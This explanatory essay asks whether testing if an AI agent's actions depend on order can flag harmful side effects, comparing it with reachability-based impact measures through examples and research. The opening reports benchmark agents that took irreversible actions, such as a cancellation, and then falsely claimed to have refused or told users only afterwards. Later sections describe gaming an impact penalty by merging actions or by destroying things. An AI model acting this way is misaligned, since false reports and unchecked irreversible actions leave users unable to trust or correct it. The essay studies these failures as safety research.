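An agent may recognise that an action is irreversible and still take it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of paired tasks that tests whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose search tool showed them only some of the matching records. The agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible, so they seem to take reversibility into account, but they seldom told the user. In one version of the test with a reversible action,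 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of those runs. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs where it acted, but only after cancelling.

The most demanding test involves an action that looks harmless. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), Zhang built 60 small worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can lock the fact it needs to change. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek Flash usually avoided reading such a record. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each read one in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. GPT-6 Luna and the two Claude models played optimally when reading locked nothing, so their mistakes came from overlooking the lock.

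A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed between a third and a half of these three models' mistakes. Repeating the reminder on every record removed most of them, and worked as well as notes explaining exactly what each record would lock. Zhang concludes that the models can spot a lock but can't be relied on to do so without a reminder on every record. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest of the five, didn't improve with any of the reminders.

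Reading disables changing, so a tester who tried the two in both orders, as the order test requires, would find the lock if they thought to treat reading as an action.

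## Does order-dependence track harm?

Order-dependence tracks harm only loosely, because a lot of it is harmless and a lot of harm doesn't depend on order. In the time-travel worlds, order-dependence does mark a real loss, because reading the wrong record first removes a change the agent still needs. Other recent tests of agents would probably miss this loss because, as Zhang notes, they check for side effects in calls that change something and count a needless read as a wasted call at most.

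Some of the objections also count against reachability-based measures, while others apply only to order-dependence:

| Objection | Example | Does it also apply to reachability? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work depends on order | washing, then drying | in a milder form |
| Harms can commute | deleting two files | no |
| Order stops mattering after total destruction | burning the only letter | no |
| The result depends on how much detail the state includes | positions of air molecules | yes |
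| The result depends on what counts as one action | "copy and burn" as a single command | hardly |
| Harm depends on what people value | a bucket of water | yes |

### Washing before drying

Washing a shirt and then drying it leaves it clean and dry, while drying it first and washing it afterwards leaves it clean and wet. Cooking, building and programming consist largely of steps like these, so an alarm based on order-dependence would constantly flag ordinary work.

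Research on software bugs gives some idea of how often order-dependence goes with harm. A data race occurs when two parts of a program that run at the same time use the same memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing fixes which goes first. One earlier method of judging races ran the program in both orders and compared the contents of memory immediately afterwards, which is in effect a test for order-dependence. Kasikci, Zamfir and Candea (2012), in *Data Races vs. Data Race Bugs*, checked this method on seven real programs, including the database SQLite.

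They found 89 races in these programs (their total of 93 includes four in toy programs). In 57 of them, only one order was possible. Comparing memory flagged all of the other 32 as harmful, but only 5 crashed or froze the program. Another 21 could change the program's output. The remaining 6 appeared harmless, though one of these affected the output for a rare combination of inputs.

Whether a changed output is harmful can be a matter of opinion. Kasikci and colleagues mention a race that may write the same log entry twice, which a developer might decide isn't worth fixing.

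Lu Zhang and Chao Wang replayed 1,878 races on the websites of 70 large companies and classed 129 of them (7%) as harmful. However, they also classified races by comparing states, so the 7% measures how often order mattered, not how often it caused damage. Order-dependence was evidently much rarer there than in the seven programs, so there is no single false-alarm rate to plan for.

One reply is to count only departures from a baseline. Doing nothing is the wrong baseline, because washing a shirt departs from it just as ruining the shirt does. The usual way of doing the job is a better one. The test would then flag an agent that dries the shirt before washing it, but not one that washes it first, even though the two orders end differently. This would prevent most false alarms about routine work. But someone would have to write down the usual order for every job, and anyone with that list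 could check the agent against it without running order tests.

An option that needs fewer comparisons is to test the agent's actions only against other people's. Washing and drying both commute with most of what the rest of the household does, so the test would not flag them. It would still flag some helpful actions, such as filling a kettle that someone is about to switch on.

Reachability-based measures penalize ordinary work less, because they put little or no penalty on steps that the agent can easily undo. For useful steps that it can't undo, such as breaking eggs, Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task's reward to outweigh the penalty. A designer could do the same when penalizing order-dependence, but the reward would then have to outweigh penalties on a large share of the steps in any job.

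### Harms that commute

Missed harms are worse than false alarms. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", where an agent does what the user asked but also causes damage. Its examples are deleting unrelated files, weakening access controls and corrupting data.

An order test on an agent's own actions works worst on the clearest side effects, because the less a harm has to do with the task, the more likely it is to commute with the task's steps. If an agent fixes a bug and also deletes an unrelated folder, the result is the same in either order. Swapping the deletion with the owner's attempt to copy a file from the folder would reveal the loss, but the tester would first have to think of that folder.

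On AXRP, Krakovna said that work on impact measures could backfire by creating a false sense of security, because designers who trust a flawed measure may leave out other safeguards. This concern is stronger for a test that doesn't flag deletions.

The obvious remedy is to also check whether an action merges states, meaning that it leads from two different states to the same one. Deleting a file does this, because the result is the same whether or not the file was already gone. If the agent can reach only finitely many states, this check catches every irreversible action, because an action that merges no states can be undone by repeating it enough times.

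Combining the two checks gives four cases, assuming that blocked actions do nothing and that the tester has checked every reachable state:

| | Commutes with every action | Order matters with some action |
|---|---|---|
| Merges no states | reversible | reversible |
| Merges some states | irreversible | could be either |

Burning the letter and lowering a counter that stops at zero both belong in the bottom right cell. Both actions merge states and fail to commute with some other action, but only burning the letter is permanent. In the bottom left cell, the agent certainly loses states, as with the two vases.

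So the remedy works, but almost entirely because of the merging check. The order test adds only a way to confirm a loss, and it does this when both orders give the same result, whereas the original proposal treated a difference as the sign of harm. The combination also gives up the main advantage of order tests, which is that they need only two short runs, because checking for merging requires knowing what an action would do in states the world isn't currently in.

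Order-dependence can also miss harm that actions cause only in combination. Suppose the fish in a river die once it holds more than 3 tonnes of waste, and two agents each discharge 2 tonnes. The fish die whichever agent goes first, because the river ends up with 4 tonnes of waste, but neither discharge alone would have killed them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that several AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a low impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch for one problem and not a general solution.

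If the waste never clears, the merging check misses this harm too. The total only goes up, so no two reachable states lead to the same one, and the guarantee doesn't apply because the total has no limit. If the river clears 2 tonnes a year, the merging check detects the harm, because "2 tonnes and live fish" and "2 tonnes and dead fish" can both lead to "4 tonnes and dead fish". An order test also detects it if waiting counts as an action, because waiting a year before the second discharge saves the fish and waiting afterwards doesn't.

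### When nothing is left to reorder

A penalty on order-dependence can reward destruction. All actions commute in an absorbing state, so an agent that reaches one pays no further penalty.

The letter world shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a designer penalizes the agent at every step, with one point for each pair of actions whose order matters in the current state. While only the original exists, order matters for copying and burning and for copying and discarding, so the penalty is 2 points. Once a copy also exists, order matters only for copying and discarding, and the penalty falls to 1. After the original has burned, no pair's order matters, so the penalty is 0.

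If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, leaving the letter alone forever incurs a total penalty of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points. Copying the letter before burning it incurs 2.9 points, and burning it immediately incurs 2, so the most destructive course has the lowest penalty.

One possible repair is to score actions only from the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The agent could receive a penalty once for each action it takes, with one point for every other action that fails to commute with it at the start. This removes the reward for destruction, but the penalty is now 2 points for copying and only 1 for burning, because copying fails to commute with two actions and burning with one.

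Scoring actions only from the starting state also misses dangers that arise later. A robot in an empty corner can swing its arm and take a step in either order with the same result, so the two actions are scored as order-independent. They keep that score even after the robot has walked over to the vase, where the order could matter.

Another repair is to charge for any change in order-dependence, compared with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The table gives the total cost of each course of action under the three rules:

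| What the agent does | Charge at every step | Scored once from the start | Change from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the letter alone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| copies it | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| copies it, then burns the original | 2.9 | 3 | 17.1 |
| burns it | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Only the last rule gives burning the uncopied letter the largest penalty. It works here because the agent loses order-dependence along with its options, so the rule is a crude substitute for measuring reachability. It would also penalize an agent for repairing a robot's jammed steering, since the repair makes order matter again. It would still not penalize breaking both vases, because the order of breaking them never mattered.

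The reachability-based measures don't reward destruction in this way, because they penalize an agent for making states or goals unreachable. Even unreachability, which penalizes a hundred broken vases no more than one, doesn't reward an agent for breaking the rest.

### How much detail?

Adding detail to the state can make two commuting actions stop commuting, but it cannot make non-commuting actions commute, because end states that match in every detail also match when some details are left out. A designer can therefore produce almost any amount of order-dependence by choosing how much detail to include.

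The data races show that comparing outcomes in too much detail picks up harmless differences. Sometimes the two orders produce identical objects at different memory addresses. Kasikci and colleagues avoid flagging such differences by comparing the programs' outputs, but that makes real differences easier to miss. Their simplest analysis missed 17 of the 26 races that could crash or freeze the program or change its output. The effects of those 17 appeared only when they tried other inputs and timings.

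A state description with too little detail leaves out the damage itself. If the state records only whether clothes are clean and dry, a jumper that shrank in the dryer counts as a success.

Reachability depends on the level of detail in the same way, since hardly any action is reversible if undoing it means returning every air molecule to its place. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested making the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that people care about. It would include a vase's colour if anyone prefers green to red or red to green, but leave out the positions of the vase's molecules. Krakovna hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from doing its job, but hadn't tried this. The same rule would suit an order test, which would then also require knowing what people care about.

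Even a coarse description doesn't deal with butterfly effects, where a tiny change grows into a large one. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, who loses. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election.

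According to Krakovna, an impact measure that ignores butterfly effects gives an agent a reason to achieve its goals through them, while penalising them creates other strange incentives. Krakovna leaned towards discouraging even beneficial ones, because people can't follow what an agent is doing if it serves apricots to influence a vote. Rewarding agents for being easy to understand might then discourage butterfly effects, though Krakovna wasn't sure this would work and said that nobody had a good definition of them.

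Armstrong and Levinstein's own approach is to count only effects that are predictable in advance. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is the largest gap, over all combinations v of these features, between two forecasts:

max |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|.

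An order test could use the same formula, with the two orders in place of "on" and "off":

max |P(v | a then b) − P(v | b then a)|.

Suppose the AI can serve breakfast and read out the news in either order. If it has no idea which order helps Alice, its forecasts for the two orders match and the test shows no difference. If it does know, the forecasts differ and the test detects this. That seems about right, since it separates steering an election from accidentally tipping one. The weak point is the forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI that calculates its own penalty might change how it makes predictions. An order test that relied on the agent's forecasts would have the same problem.

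### Judging sequences instead of states

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) leaves out states because they are hard to describe. Advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe, and nobody knows which features would warn of a catastrophe. By contrast, developers decide which actions an agent can take, and the agent can observe its own actions directly. Osogami assumes that developers will exclude any action that is dangerous by itself, so the remaining danger comes from long sequences of individually harmless actions.

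In its simplest form, the proposal limits how many steps an agent may take in a row without human involvement. The agent may take T steps once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk, whatever state they start from. Osogami claims that there are more dangerous sequences among the longer ones, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

This supports one premise of the order-dependence idea, that actions can be safe separately and dangerous in combination, but it doesn't support using order-dependence as a warning sign. Copying before burning and burning before copying both take two steps, so a limit on the number of steps would allow both or forbid both. An order test also has to compare end states, which Osogami thinks regulators can't observe.

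Osogami also suggests approving sequences that are similar enough to ones already known to be safe. Commuting could help here. If ten different actions all commute at every state, all 3,628,800 orders lead to the same end state, so a regulator who cares only about the end state could test one order and approve the rest. The regulator would be using order-dependence to decide where a new test is needed, not to detect harm.

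Both approaches depend on what counts as one action. Osogami acknowledges this for length and suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside systems, rather than every word fragment a model generates.

How a designer divides an agent's behavior into actions can determine whether an order test has anything to test. If a single "archive" command copies a letter and burns the original, there is no pair of actions to swap. A designer could combine actions this way to avoid a warning from the test without making the agent any safer. Splitting an action can instead create order-dependence. Burning a letter might become striking a match and touching the match to the paper, and the order of those two steps matters.

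Reachability-based measures largely avoid this problem. Whether the agent archives the letter in one step or two, it can't get the original back. Discounted scores change a little because they depend on the number of steps.

### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in front of the pool, and the robot would kick it in on the way. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The question is whether anyone can undo the kick.

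In the first of Armstrong's three cases, the bucket holds ordinary water, so only the amount matters and someone can refill it from the pool. In the second, the water has been carefully balanced for an industrial process, so the exact balance of salts matters and restoring it takes a lot of work. In the third, the water is from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died, so the exact molecules matter and restoring them is impossible.

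Nearly every action does irreparable harm by *some* possible standard, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket rather than avoid it, and Armstrong argues that we can determine when only from human preferences.

An order test can't distinguish the three cases either. Suppose the owner is about to top up the bucket from the pool. The bucket ends up full if the robot kicks it first and empty if the owner tops it up first, so the test shows a difference whatever the water was. If the owner is instead about to tip the bucket into the pool, it ends up empty in both orders, so the test shows no difference whatever the water was.

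In the comments on Armstrong's post, Krakovna gave two ways for an impact measure to handle the bucket. If the robot's task is urgent, such as putting out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designer can reduce the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. If the water is precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or goals that involve it, perhaps by inferring what people want from how they have arranged the world. Krakovna thought an impact measure could use information about values, as long as it needed less of it than learning human values in general would. Armstrong agreed, arguing that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

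A penalty on order-dependence can use only the first of these methods, since it has no states or goals to weight.

Turner thought the example rested on a mistaken view of the problem, because attainable utility preservation is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out how much they care about a bucket. Turner also expected the agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would affect most of the agent's auxiliary goals. Armstrong replied that this doesn't help when kicking the bucket is the right thing to do.

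Another commenter, Michael Cohen, defended Turner's measure differently, arguing that if the salt mixture is expensive to replace, losing it sets back every goal that uses it by roughly the replacement cost. The measure would then protect expensive water more than cheap water without any information about human preferences. This defense works for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which is useless for almost any goal except the widow's.

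By the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna thought an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. It might still be worth having, because a separate term for low impact would make an agent's reward easier to interpret.

Turner goes further in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), arguing that an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can achieve their goals, however much or little it changes the world. Losing your keys moves a small piece of metal but can ruin your day. A commenter gives the opposite case, in which moving a pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri is an enormous physical change but makes no difference to a person who couldn't have reached the money anyway. On this view, even the term "side effect" assumes a goal to which the effect is incidental.

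This makes impact harder to calculate. Another commenter objected that an AI would seem to need a detailed understanding of human values to know what has a high impact on people. Turner replied that the theory only describes why people find things impactful, and that the approach to AI design Turner favoured wouldn't require learning those values. Another problem raised in the discussion concerns measuring what people *think* they can achieve. An AI that tried to keep those estimates high would have a reason to distract a driver about to realise the car was heading for a cliff.

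The same argument counts against both reachability and order-dependence when they compare states without regard to anyone's goals. Even a data race can change from harmless to harmful when someone states a requirement. In one of the seven programs, a race could produce a negative timestamp, which the program later overwrote. The race counted as harmful only because Kasikci and colleagues had set their tool to require positive timestamps.

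An order test could take values into account by comparing how well off a person is after each order. If V(x) is how well the person can achieve their goals from state x, the tester would measure

|V(b(a(s))) − V(a(b(s)))|.

This would ignore differences that don't matter to the person, such as where the ash fell. But it is still zero for the two vases, whatever the person values. Knowing what people value can therefore prevent an order test's false alarms, but it can't reveal a harm that is the same in either order.
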